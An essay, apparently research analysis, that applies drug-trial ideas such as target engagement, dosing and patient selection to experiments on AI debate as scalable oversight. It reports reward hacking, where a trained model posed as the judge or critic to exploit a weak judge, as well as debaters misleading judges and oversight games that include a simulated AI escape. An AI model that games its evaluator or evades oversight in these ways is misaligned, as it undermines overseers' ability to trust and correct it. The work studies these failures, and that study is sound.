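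*Failure of iniparib to inhibit poly(ADP-Ribose) polymerase in vitro* (2012) compared the drug with the PARP inhibitors olaparib and veliparib, and also found little or no effect on PARP in intact cells. The paper concluded that iniparib's effects "should not be used to guide decisions about other PARP inhibitors". Both teams could be confident in their negative findings because the known inhibitors had worked in the same tests.

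Iniparib's developers had checked for target engagement. *Tissue-Based Approaches to Study Pharmacodynamic Endpoints in Early Phase Oncology Clinical Trials* (Ang, Kaye and Banerji, 2012) reports that early trials used PARP inhibition in patients' blood cells to confirm that the drug was acting and to choose the dose. Nobody had published evidence of PARP inhibition in a patient's tumour. The blood test may have picked up some other effect of the drug, though this is a guess. An earlier test also suggested that iniparib's breakdown product blocks PARP, but that test used the enzyme outside cells.

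Doctors can sample blood and skin repeatedly, and these samples sometimes reflect what a drug does in the tumour. Ang and colleagues describe a cancer drug, LAQ824, that changed its target to a similar degree in blood cells and in tumours. The drug gefitinib acted on its target in both skin and tumour samples, but did no better than placebo in a phase III trial of unselected lung cancer patients.

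Mistaking iniparib for a PARP inhibitor might have led a company to abandon a sound idea. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* recounts that iniparib's phase III failure raised serious concerns about the whole approach of blocking PARP. Yet olaparib and veliparib, which do block PARP, had strong effects in BRCA-mutant models.

### Target engagement in psychotherapy

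Debate works through words and has no molecule to trace, so the closest precedent for this kind of check comes from psychotherapy. In 2014 the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began to require target engagement in the clinical trials it funds, for psychological treatments as well as drugs. *NIMH to Implement New Strategy for Evaluating Psychiatric Research Proposals* (Psychiatric News, 2014) quotes NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, who wanted treatments to serve also "as probes to generate information about the mechanisms underlying a disorder".

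The institute was already trying this with drugs. NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trials (FAST)* describes a programme that ran from 2012 to 2015, in which researchers used small trials to check whether a compound acted on the brain as intended before testing it more extensively. In one trial, blocking the kappa opioid receptor changed activity in brain circuits for reward and pleasure, which made the receptor a promising target for further trials.

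In its plan for the wider rule, NIMH argued that trials that measure only symptoms show little about how a treatment might work, whatever their result. It defined target engagement as verifying that the treatment had the predicted effect on its target, which could be a molecule, a brain circuit, a behaviour or something interpersonal.

Grants for new psychosocial treatments have two stages, according to Grantable's copy of an official notice, *Development of Psychosocial Therapeutic and Preventive Interventions for Mental Disorders*. Researchers first receive up to two years of funding to test whether the treatment engages its target and to work out how to deliver it. They can then receive up to three more years to repeat the finding and test whether engagement goes along with clinical improvement. NIMH (2016) describes the decision between the stages as "Go/No Go", and a treatment proceeds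 to a large trial only if there is evidence of engagement and an early sign of benefit. NIMH (2025) still used this approach when inviting new proposals.

*Engagement intervention versus treatment as usual for young adults* describes a trial designed this way, which tested a programme meant to keep young people with serious mental illness in treatment. The researchers thought that beliefs about treatment, stigma, mistrust and hope affected whether people stayed. They asked whether the programme changed these attitudes, whether it kept people in treatment, and whether the attitudes affected staying. If the programme failed, the answers would help show whether it hadn't changed the attitudes or whether changing them made no difference to staying.

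Psychological targets are often hard to name. A therapist may be working on a patient's communication, relationships and sense of identity at once. The 2020 review *Identifying Functional Mechanisms in Psychotherapy* concluded that researchers are still some way from knowing for certain how psychotherapies work. Drugs for mental illness have a milder form of the problem. In 2020 an NIMH working group was still asking what should count as target engagement for medications (*2020 NAMHC Workgroup on Drug Development*).

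Measurements of the target can also be misleading. *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* used behavioural tasks to test whether brief exercises based on parts of the therapy changed how people thought. The researchers cautioned that the effects were probably inflated, because the tasks came straight after the exercises and participants may have responded as they thought the researchers wanted. Attendance is an even poorer measure, and *From Association to Action*, a 2026 review of lifestyle treatments for multiple sclerosis, advises against using it or programme completion as a substitute for measured change in the target.

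The rule also has critics. *How We Got Here*, a 2022 editorial, says NIMH's change of priorities has "effectively eliminated funding" for randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy in the United States. Drug companies pay for drug trials, but psychotherapy has no comparable funder. The editorial also objects that the rule pushes researchers towards narrow treatments with an easily measured target, such as computer programs that train people to associate themselves with positive ideas. Practical questions go unanswered, such as how many sessions patients need and which therapies suit which patients.

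NIMH had answered earlier versions of these objections in 2016. It said it also accepted psychological targets, such as attention and impulsivity. It argued that existing therapies do not work for everyone and that overall results had not clearly improved in decades. If a therapy helped patients but its proposed target was wrong, researchers could apply for a new grant to test a different one.

The reply answers the complaint about biological targets well but is weaker on funding. Neither side gives the number of psychotherapy trials before and after the rule. The editorial reports that about 90% of the institute's budget now goes to neuroscience, but it traces the shift to Insel's appointment in 2002, twelve years before the rule, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of any decline.

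The offer of a new grant also assumes that somebody has found that the therapy works. If researchers stop a study because the target did not change, they may never learn whether patients would have improved. NIMH acknowledges that exposure therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, both now well accepted, came out of trials in which nobody checked whether a defined target had changed.

Oversight researchers can avoid this problem by measuring accuracy alongside engagement, whether or not they find engagement. Testing a protocol usually costs far less than a clinical trial, so they have little to gain from stopping early. They would still face cases where the two results disagree. *Experimental Therapeutics*, a paper from an NIMH workshop, treats disagreements between the results for the target and the results for patients as dilemmas.

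### A chain of engagement for debate

For cancer drugs, Ang and colleagues recommend a sequence of questions called the pharmacological audit trail, which resembles Visser's scheme but starts a step earlier, with whether the target is present in the tumour. The chain for debate has four links: the honest side states the decisive point, the judge registers it, the judge's belief moves, and the verdict improves. The honest side is the one arguing for the right answer, and a point is decisive if a judge who understood and accepted it would have enough reason to choose that answer. The measures described below for each link are also inferences, drawn from the drug schemes and NIMH's rule.

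Suppose a debate is about whether a company can enforce a contract, and the decisive point is that the customer was 17 when she signed it. Before reading the debate, an expert who knows the answer writes this point down. Two other readers then check independently whether the honest side made the point. If they often disagree, the expert has described the point too loosely. An AI model could do the checking once its ratings match those of people on a sample of debates. Some questions may have no decisive point that the judge could follow, and researchers should count these separately, since even an excellent debater would fail on them.

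A point can appear in the transcript without the judge taking it in, just as a patient can attend every therapy session and not change. To test whether the judge registered the customer's age, researchers can ask how old she was and why it matters. They should ask after the verdict, so the question doesn't act as a hint. They should also ask about some points that neither side made, to catch judges who claim to remember everything. With an AI judge, they can put these questions to a separate copy of the conversation.

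To see whether the judge's belief changed, researchers can ask the judge for the probability of each answer before and after the debate. A change doesn't show that the decisive point caused it, because the judge may have responded to a confident tone or another argument. A better test is to replace the point with a neutral remark of similar length in the transcript for a random half of the judges. If both halves give the same average probability afterward, the point made no difference on average. Researchers can show both versions to the same AI judge in separate runs, but a person who has read one version will remember it when reading the other.

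The last link requires a comparison with what the judge would have decided without help. Researchers can ask human judges for an answer before the debate, but some will then stick to it. Using separate groups with and without the debate avoids this problem, but with one judge per question it shows only the average gain, not how many wrong answers the debate corrected or how many right answers it made wrong.

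Researchers who studied iniparib in the laboratory also ran known PARP inhibitors through the same tests to make sure the tests could detect PARP inhibition. In a debate experiment, researchers could take the same precaution by telling some judges the decisive point, with an expert's assurance that it is true. If these judges still choose the wrong answer, either the point was not decisive or the judges cannot use it. If they choose the right answer but the test of whether they registered the point comes back negative, the test is faulty.

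Judges' own accounts of which arguments persuaded them can mislead at every link, though they are much easier to collect. A judge who already favoured the right answer may attribute the decision to the decisive point even if it had no effect. Another may deny being influenced by a forceful but false argument. Fluent writing can make people feel they understand a point that they could not apply. Judges who know that the experiment is about debate may exaggerate how much the debate helped, much as participants in a therapy study may try to please the researchers.

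An AI judge's explanation has a similar weakness, because it may be plausible yet leave out whatever changed the judge's verdict. NIMH asks for objective, quantifiable and reproducible measures of engagement, and these explanations are rarely any of the three. They can still help researchers decide which arguments to test by removing them from the transcript.

### A worked example of engagement without much benefit

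An invented example shows how a debate can engage the judge and still produce almost no gain. A judge answers 200 questions without help and gets 100 wrong. The table shows what happens to those 100 questions through a debate.

| Step | Questions | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is wrong without help | 100 | |
| Honest side makes the decisive point | 60 | 60% |
| Judge registers it | 36 | 60% |
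| Judge switches to the right answer | 18 | 50% |

The judge's belief moved on at least 18 questions. It may have moved on others without changing the verdict, for example if the judge raised its probability for the right answer from 10% to 40%.

Debate also affects the 100 questions that the judge had right. On 14 of these, misleading arguments talk the judge out of the correct answer. The judge therefore finishes with 100 + 18 − 14 = 104 right answers, and accuracy rises from 50% to 52%. As a general formula,

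gain = (W × a × b × c − R × s) / N,

where W and R are the numbers of questions the judge gets wrong and right without help, and N is their total. The honest side makes the decisive point in a share a of the W questions, the judge registers it in a share b of those, and switches in a share c of those. The debate spoils a share s of the R right answers. Here the gain is

(100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.14) / 200 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

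Researchers who recorded only accuracy would almost certainly report a null result. The debate changed 32 answers, 18 for the better and 14 for the worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time.

With the counts for each link, they could work out what to improve. If the honest side made the decisive point in 90% of the debates instead of 60%, the judge would correct 27 answers and the gain would be 6.5 points. Raising registration from 60% to 90% would have the same effect, because the shares multiply. Halving the number of spoiled answers would bring the gain to 5.5 points.

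These calculations change one number at a time, which may be impossible in practice. Experimenters often use the same model for both sides of a debate, so a more skilful model might make the decisive point more often and also mislead the judge more often. A judge who took more notice of arguments would be more influenced by both the decisive point and the misleading arguments. Similarly, a higher dose of a drug can strengthen its side effects along with its benefit.

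The counts also include some changes that the debate didn't cause. A judge who answers the same questions twice without help will change a few answers by chance. If this happened on 5% of the questions, it would add about five apparent corrections and five apparent spoiled answers. The net gain would stay the same, but the debate would seem to have changed more answers than it did. Researchers can estimate the number of chance changes by having some judges answer twice without a debate.

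To learn whether true arguments have an advantage, researchers would also need to know how many misleading arguments the judge registered. Suppose the judge registered one on 70 of the 100 questions it had right and gave in on 14 of them, or 20%, compared with 50% for the decisive points. True arguments would then be considerably more persuasive, and the gain would be small mostly because of points that the honest side never made or the judge never took in. If the judge instead registered misleading arguments on only 28 questions and gave in on 14, the rate would also be 50%, and true arguments would have no advantage over false ones, even though the overall gain would still be 2 points.

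## Checking the dose and how the treatment was made

A treatment that barely acts on its target may need a higher dose or a different design. CAR-T cells, immune cells that doctors engineer to attack cancer, needed a different design because the first versions recognised tumours but did not last long. A redesigned version later produced lasting remissions at a far lower dose.

### How researchers read a dose-response curve

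Drug researchers test whether a dose was too low by randomly assigning patients to a placebo or one of several doses, then plotting the average benefit at each dose. This dose-response curve usually rises, then levels off as the drug saturates its target.

For a drug that binds to a receptor in the simplest way, the share of receptors it occupies is

occupancy = C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration at the receptor and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. Going from 50% to 90% occupancy takes nine times as much drug. The table shows invented results for two drugs with the same target. Drug B needs nine times the dose of drug A for the same occupancy, and the benefit is the improvement over placebo in points on a symptom scale.

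| Dose | Drug A: occupancy | Drug A: benefit | Drug B: occupancy | Drug B: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 3 mg | 75% | −0.2 | 25% | 0.7 |
| 9 mg | 90% | 0.0 | 50% | 1.8 |

Drug A occupied 90% of the receptors and showed no benefit. If 90% is enough for the drug to work and the trial could have detected a benefit, this result counts against the idea that targeting these receptors helps patients. Drug B's benefit was still rising at the highest dose tested, where it occupied only half of the receptors. A company that had tested only 3 mg of drug B might have reported a null result and abandoned a good target.

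A flat curve is much weaker evidence if nobody measured what the drug did to its target, because every dose may have been too low. If researchers had tested BIIB122 only at lower doses, for example, the curve for the urine marker of lysosomal function would have been flat.

Side effects can stop researchers from trying a higher dose. Drug B would need 81 mg to occupy 90% of the receptors. If patients cannot tolerate more than 20 mg, no trial of drug B can properly test the idea. Side effects similarly limited xanomeline until researchers added trospium.

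### How CAR-T cells were redesigned

In CAR-T therapy, doctors take T cells from a patient's blood, give them an artificial receptor and return them to the patient. The receptor binds to a protein on cancer cells and triggers the T cell to kill them. According to Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), the first-generation cells killed tumour cells well in the laboratory but produced no lasting responses in patients.

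The cells might have failed to recognise the cancer inside the body, or the receptor's signal might have been too weak. Researchers looked for the fault in small trials, usually of fewer than ten patients, and used a DNA test to count the engineered cells in the blood. The cells were easy to detect after the infusion, but their numbers soon fell. Other experiments showed that the cells could recognise and kill cancer cells in patients, although this activity also declined.

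Immunologists already knew a likely reason. A T cell needs a second activation signal to keep working, and the first-generation receptor supplied only the first. Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a component called 4-1BB, which supplies the second signal. In a study published in 2011, they gave a leukaemia patient about 150,000 of the new cells per kilogram of body weight. A first-generation trial in kidney cancer had used a dose more than 100 times higher.

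The new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients and remained detectable for months. In ELIANA, a later phase II trial in children and young adults with relapsed or treatment-resistant leukaemia, 82% of treated patients went into complete remission. About 55–60% survived for five years, whereas 10–20% of such patients had done so before.

A rough calculation shows why a larger dose of the old cells would have been a poor remedy. Suppose half of them disappeared every three days (an invented figure). With a dose 100 times larger, the count would take about 6.6 more halvings (log₂(100) ≈ 6.6), or about 20 more days, to fall to any given level. A dose with a hundredth as many cells as the larger one would reach ten times the larger dose's starting count if its cells multiplied a thousandfold.

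The two doses are only loosely comparable because kidney cancer and leukaemia are different diseases. ELIANA also standardised the chemotherapy patients received before the infusion, so the second signal may not explain all the improvement. The blood counts are better evidence of what was wrong with the old cells because they tracked those cells directly.

Underdosing and bad construction need separate tests. Researchers check for underdosing by giving more of the same treatment, and for bad construction by changing one part while keeping the amount the same. Measurements can suggest which test to try first. A count that is low from the start suggests the dose was too small, while a count that starts high and then collapses suggests a problem with the design.

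### What dose could mean in a debate

A debate has no single dose, because researchers can vary the number of turns, the judge's time, and the debaters' skill and amount of training. The table, which is an inference from drug research, separates increasing each of these from changing the protocol.

| Quantity | Giving more | Changing the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Add another rebuttal | Replace a second advocate with a critic |
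| Judge time | Allow 20 minutes instead of 10 | Give the judge a way to check quotations |
| Debater skill | Pick the best of 16 draft arguments instead of the best of 4 | Use a different model |
| Debater training | Train for more steps | Reward the debater for something else |

### Debater skill

The best-known measurement of debater skill used models that are now old. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debate had three rounds, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. AI judges got 76% of answers right with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges got 88%, 78% and 60%.

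To vary the debaters' skill, the team had one model write several versions of each argument and another pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. They built 20 debaters from four models this way and ranked them in a tournament using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions.

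Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Skill helped both sides, but helped the side with the right answer more. But in consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate.

The consultancy result may partly reflect a judge that accepted the adviser's answers too readily. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge accepted them about 90% of the time. The speaker describes a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge. Debate was still the only protocol where stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

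Much of the range in skill came from using different models, which is closer to comparing different drugs than different doses. But accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Khan and colleagues looked at only two models and varied the number of drafts. Persuasiveness stopped rising after 16 drafts for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model. This may not be a true ceiling, because when the team went to 32 drafts they also switched to a setting that produced more varied text, and they suspect that it made some arguments worse.

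Human judges' accuracy was probably still rising with debater skill. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the side with the right answer had used its evidence poorly, often by missing a quotation that would have settled the question. People were also less accurate when judging two weaker debaters. Results for these two were very similar even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, so a skill scale based on AI judges may not work for people.

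### Debater training and its side effects

Training can also make debaters more skilful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the follow-up that the talk describes, reports that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained, and suggests that more training would help further.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked accuracy over a much longer course of training. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

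Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary posing as the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly held. Training on the known answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45,

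or 45% of the possible gain.

A comparison early in training could have missed debate's benefit, which came mainly from avoiding the later decline. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch went towards solving problems and the model learned in smaller steps. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why it stayed below the level reached with known answers.

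Debate training also had something like a side effect in early runs. The critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Limiting the length of debate arguments because length can sway the judge is like keeping a drug's dose too low because of its side effects. If an error takes 300 words to explain, an experiment with a 150-word limit cannot show whether the judge would have understood the explanation, so a null result on such problems would be weak evidence against debate. Raising the limit would not resolve this unless researchers first found a judge that length did not sway.

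### Turns and judge time

Extra debate turns have often added little. The 2022 experiments on reading passages found no significant benefit with either one turn or two. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, leaving the judge with only the proposed answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time, so one critique apparently provided nearly all of the benefit. In the other two pairings, debate did not help with or without rebuttals.

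More rounds can also make judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. Weaker judges became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while a stronger judge stayed accurate. Yet 44% of the human judges who answered a survey said more than three rounds would be useful.

Kenton and colleagues found a case where an extra turn helped. They weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver rebut the critic then made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate, nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

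The two findings about weak judges conflict, but the experiments differed in several ways. The judges in the story debates could not read the story and had to rely on the debaters, while the mathematics judge could see the whole problem and its debaters had trained against it. These tests of extra turns also used AI judges, so it is unclear whether longer debates would help human judges. Researchers should not use a curve measured with one judge and task to choose the number of turns for another.

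Judge time is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied how long a person could spend on a question. People spend longer on hard questions, so comparing fast and slow judges would be misleading. A proper test would randomly assign people to different time limits and check that those with more time used it.

Some experiments increased the number of judgements instead. Khan and colleagues asked an AI judge to decide each debate several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes reduced errors by 19%, and further votes did not reduce them further. Pooling the verdicts of several people raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%.

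Carro and colleagues also found that a weighted vote helped human judges, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of three to seven AI judges showed no significant gain. More votes can cancel out occasional mistakes, but they don't help much if every judge makes the same mistake.

### More of a protocol or a different one

In a test close to the CAR-T comparison, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second independent consultant on code problems, which roughly doubled the computing spent on consultancy. Consultancy still fell short of debate where debate had helped. The second consultant added more advocacy but, unlike the critic, did not independently check the first answer.

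The quotations in the story debates had a similar effect. When Khan and colleagues removed them, leaving only the debaters' arguments, the AI judge became less accurate because debaters could more easily lie for the wrong answer. The judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. A null result from the arguments-only version could have led researchers to add rounds when the debate needed better evidence.

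How the two sides interact can also affect the result. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers, so they may not hold for others.

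A critic may also know the answer but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train a critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which it learned to do. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy. If so, a more knowledgeable critic would help little, and researchers would do better to work on how the judge responds to criticism.

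### The capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as an AI system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a flaw in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

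The researchers expected skill at each game to follow a curve much like a drug's dose-response curve: flat for models too weak to play, rising with capability, then flat again once extra capability no longer helped. In debates on questions about common falsehoods, stronger judges did better, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Greater debater skill neither helped nor hurt the judge, unlike in the earlier story debates. With only 20 questions from each data set, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

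Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each overseer helps supervise a somewhat stronger one.

| Game | Estimated success | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% | Almost none |
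| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Almost none |

Debate has the highest figure, but the judge would still do little better than chance. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so all four figures are extrapolations and are better read as a warning about large gaps than as a measurement of debate.

### Why debater skill is not a true dose

Raising debater skill differs from raising a drug's dose, which lies on one scale and can increase without changing the molecule. Greater skill strengthens the honest and dishonest sides together. Further training can also change the kind of argument a model makes, as it did when critiques grew longer in the mathematics experiment.

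The rating formula makes the problem easier to see. If A is the honest side's rating minus the dishonest side's, the judge's expected accuracy is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

A 200-point advantage for the honest side gives an accuracy of 76%. If training adds 100 points to each side, the advantage is still 200 and accuracy does not change. If it adds 100 points to the honest side and 200 to the dishonest side, the advantage falls to 100 and accuracy falls to 64%.

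If judge accuracy stays flat as debaters become more skilled, the judge could be ignoring both sides, or both sides could be improving equally. Researchers can tell these apart by strengthening one side at a time on questions with known answers. If making the honest side much stronger doesn't change accuracy, the judge is probably not using the arguments. If accuracy rises when the honest side improves and falls just as much when the dishonest side does, the judge is responding to skill, and arguing for the correct answer gives the honest side no extra advantage.

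## Checking that the right patients, judges and questions were tested

A drug can reach its target at a sufficient dose and still show no benefit if researchers give it to patients it cannot help or measure an outcome it does not change. Both seem to have happened with mepolizumab, an asthma drug that had disappointing results in trials in 2000 and 2007 but was approved in 2015.

### Interleukin-5 antibodies in asthma

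Mepolizumab is an antibody that blocks interleukin-5, a signalling protein the body needs to make white blood cells called eosinophils. These cells collect in the airways of many people with asthma, and researchers thought they caused much of the disease. For mepolizumab to work, it had to reduce eosinophils, and having fewer of them had to improve the patient's asthma.

Leckie, Brinke and colleagues (2000), in *Effects of an interleukin-5 blocking monoclonal antibody on eosinophils*, tested a single infusion of the antibody. The review *Anti-Interleukin 5 (IL-5) and IL-5Ra Biological Drugs* describes the participants as 24 non-smoking men with mild allergic asthma. Four weeks after the higher dose, the blood eosinophil count was 84% lower than on placebo. When the men inhaled an allergen, eosinophils made up 12.2% of the cells in sputum on placebo and 0.9% on the higher dose. Yet the drug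 did not significantly affect the airway narrowing that occurred hours after the allergen, or the airways' sensitivity to histamine. The team concluded that the results called into question the role of eosinophils in these two reactions.

The drug had clearly acted on its target, and a failure after that point usually counts against the idea behind the drug. But only eight men received each dose, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Das (2001), in *Bronchial asthma and interleukin-5*, suggested that patients might need the antibody more often.

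*A study to evaluate safety and efficacy of mepolizumab* reports a larger trial, in which 362 patients with persistent symptoms received three monthly infusions of the drug or a placebo. Eosinophils fell again, but no clinical outcome improved significantly. Papathanassiou, Loukides and Bakakos (2016), in *Severe asthma*, recall that people saw this as the "final nail in the coffin" for the approach.

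The 2007 trial did show a hint of benefit. Patients on the higher dose had fewer asthma attacks, with a p-value of 0.065, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 6.5% of the time if the drug did nothing. The trial was too small to test this properly, and its researchers called for trials that measured attacks in patients with persistently high eosinophils in their airways.

Later trials did so with new patients, and the drug worked. The largest was *Mepolizumab for severe eosinophilic asthma (DREAM)* (2012), which enrolled patients who had repeated severe attacks and signs of eosinophilic inflammation. Patients on placebo had 2.40 attacks a year, compared with 1.15 to 1.46 for those on the three doses of the drug.

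| Year | Patients | Lung function or airway sensitivity | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24 with mild asthma | No significant effect | Not an outcome |
| 2007 | 362 with persistent symptoms | No significant effect | Possibly fewer at the higher dose |
| 2009 | 61 with eosinophilic asthma and repeated attacks | No significant effect | Significantly fewer |
| 2012 | 621 with eosinophilic asthma and repeated attacks | Little or no improvement | 39–52% fewer |
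| 2014 | 576 with eosinophilic asthma and repeated attacks | Small improvement | 47–53% fewer |

Researchers had changed both the patients and the main outcome, and the change in outcome may have mattered at least as much as the change in patients. In the 2009 trial, *Mepolizumab and exacerbations of refractory eosinophilic asthma*, the drug prevented attacks without making the airways less sensitive, even though the patients had eosinophilic asthma. Leckie's team may therefore have been right about airway sensitivity, but it would have been wrong to conclude that lowering eosinophils does not help people with asthma.

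The choice of patients mattered too. *Taking a Breather*, a 2022 review, says the early trials selected patients by their symptoms and lung function instead of their eosinophil counts. *Baseline Characteristics of Patients Enrolled in Clinical Trials of Biologics* reports a later analysis of the 2012 and 2014 trials, in which mepolizumab reduced attacks by 52% in patients with at least 150 eosinophils per microlitre of blood and by 70% in those with at least 500, but worked less well in those below 150. No trial changed only the patients or only the outcome, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

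Too low a dose probably doesn't explain the early failures. Leckie's higher dose comes to 750 mg for a man weighing 75 kg, and in 2012 a tenth of that amount, given monthly, worked about as well as 750 mg. The length of treatment could still have contributed, since the men in 2000 received one infusion and the patients in 2012 received 13.

### Room to improve

Patients in the successful trials also had many attacks to prevent. Ortega, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Mepolizumab Treatment in Patients with Severe Eosinophilic Asthma*, accepted only people with at least two attacks in the previous year. If a drug halves the number of attacks, a patient who would have had 2.4 a year avoids 1.2 of them, while one who would have had 0.2 avoids only 0.1, which a trial could easily miss.

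Trials of drugs for the cognitive symptoms of schizophrenia have often not met this requirement. Zhu describes the impairment as a score at least one standard deviation below that of healthy people. Only 10 of the 87 trials in the review that Zhu cites required patients to have a measured deficit, and none reported grouping patients by degree of impairment at enrollment.

Including patients who don't have the deficit a drug treats lowers the average effect in a trial. Suppose a drug raises impaired patients' scores by 6 points and does nothing for anyone else. If half the patients in a trial are impaired, the average gain is 3 points. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect, so this trial needs about four times as many patients as one that enrols only impaired patients.

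The eligibility figures show that most of these trials were poorly designed to find a benefit, but the drugs may still not have worked. Zhu, who works for the drug company Astellas, does not report whether the ten trials with a measured deficit did better than the other 77.

A suitable patient needs both a deficit to correct and a brain that can still respond to treatment. Zhu calls this remaining capacity to change "room to move" and suggests testing for it with a single dose of memantine, a drug that can strengthen the brain's early response to sound. Patients who show this strengthening may be the ones a longer treatment could help.

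### Suitable judges and questions

Enrichment means selecting the participants and cases in which a treatment is most likely to show an effect. In an oversight experiment, researchers have to select judges and questions together, because a question that is too easy for one judge may be impossible for another. The rest of this comparison with drug trials is an inference, though the experiments described below support parts of it.

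Debate cannot help much if the judges already know the answers. Judges who answer 95% of the questions correctly without help can gain at most 5 percentage points from debate.

Judges who know nothing about a subject may also have little room to improve if the comparison condition lets them consult a very accurate model. If the model is right 98% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 98%, and debate can add at most 2 percentage points. Researchers should therefore measure room to improve from the comparison group's accuracy, which may be much higher than the judges' accuracy without help.

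On some questions, judges have plenty of room to improve their scores, but no debate could help. The answer may depend on a measurement nobody has made, or on a proof too long for the judge to follow. The answer key may also be wrong, and then a debate that leads the judge to the truth will count as a failure.

An invented set of questions shows how these cases combine. The judge chooses between two answers and guesses when it does not know.

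| Type of question | Share of questions | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge already knows the answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| No argument the judge can follow would settle it | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| The judge does not know, and an argument can settle it | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Debate raises accuracy by 30 points on the last type of question but by only 6 points overall, from 75% to 81%. By the same inverse-square rule, an experiment on the full set would need about 25 times as many judgements to detect the effect as one on only the suitable questions.

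Researchers can look for suitable questions before the experiment. They can ask the judge each question several times without help to see which ones it already answers correctly. They can then give it the decisive point on the remaining questions to see which of those it could get right. This resembles the memantine test because it checks whether the judge can respond at all before anyone tries the full treatment.

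### Human and AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested different kinds of judge on one set of questions. They ran five experiments in which the judges were people, 507 in total, and more than 40 in which the judges were AI models. The questions were 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair, for example, concerned whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research into them.

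The judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They had also said beforehand whether they thought the technology existed. The team balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges were wrong about this and therefore had a mistake to correct.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate on the question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
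| A consultancy session on the question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The team adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests it ran, so some of them reach 1.0.

People switched from the wrong statement to the right one about equally often after a debate (20.7% of people) and after consultancy (20.0%). But only 4.3% switched from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.5% after consultancy. In this experiment, debate's advantage came mostly from fewer people switching away from right answers.

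The last row of the table tests transfer, with people reading a debate about one question and then answering another about the same technology. Carro's team suggests that the benefit carried over, because these people's final accuracy was close to that of people who answered the question under debate. However, that accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment leaves open whether debate's benefit transfers.

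The gain of 16.3 points may also overstate how much debate improves people's accuracy. Two other groups answered after reading the same kind of debate, before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (p = 0.118) and from 50.5% to 54.3% (p = 1.0). The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points.

The AI judges started much higher when the team simply asked them the questions.

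| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
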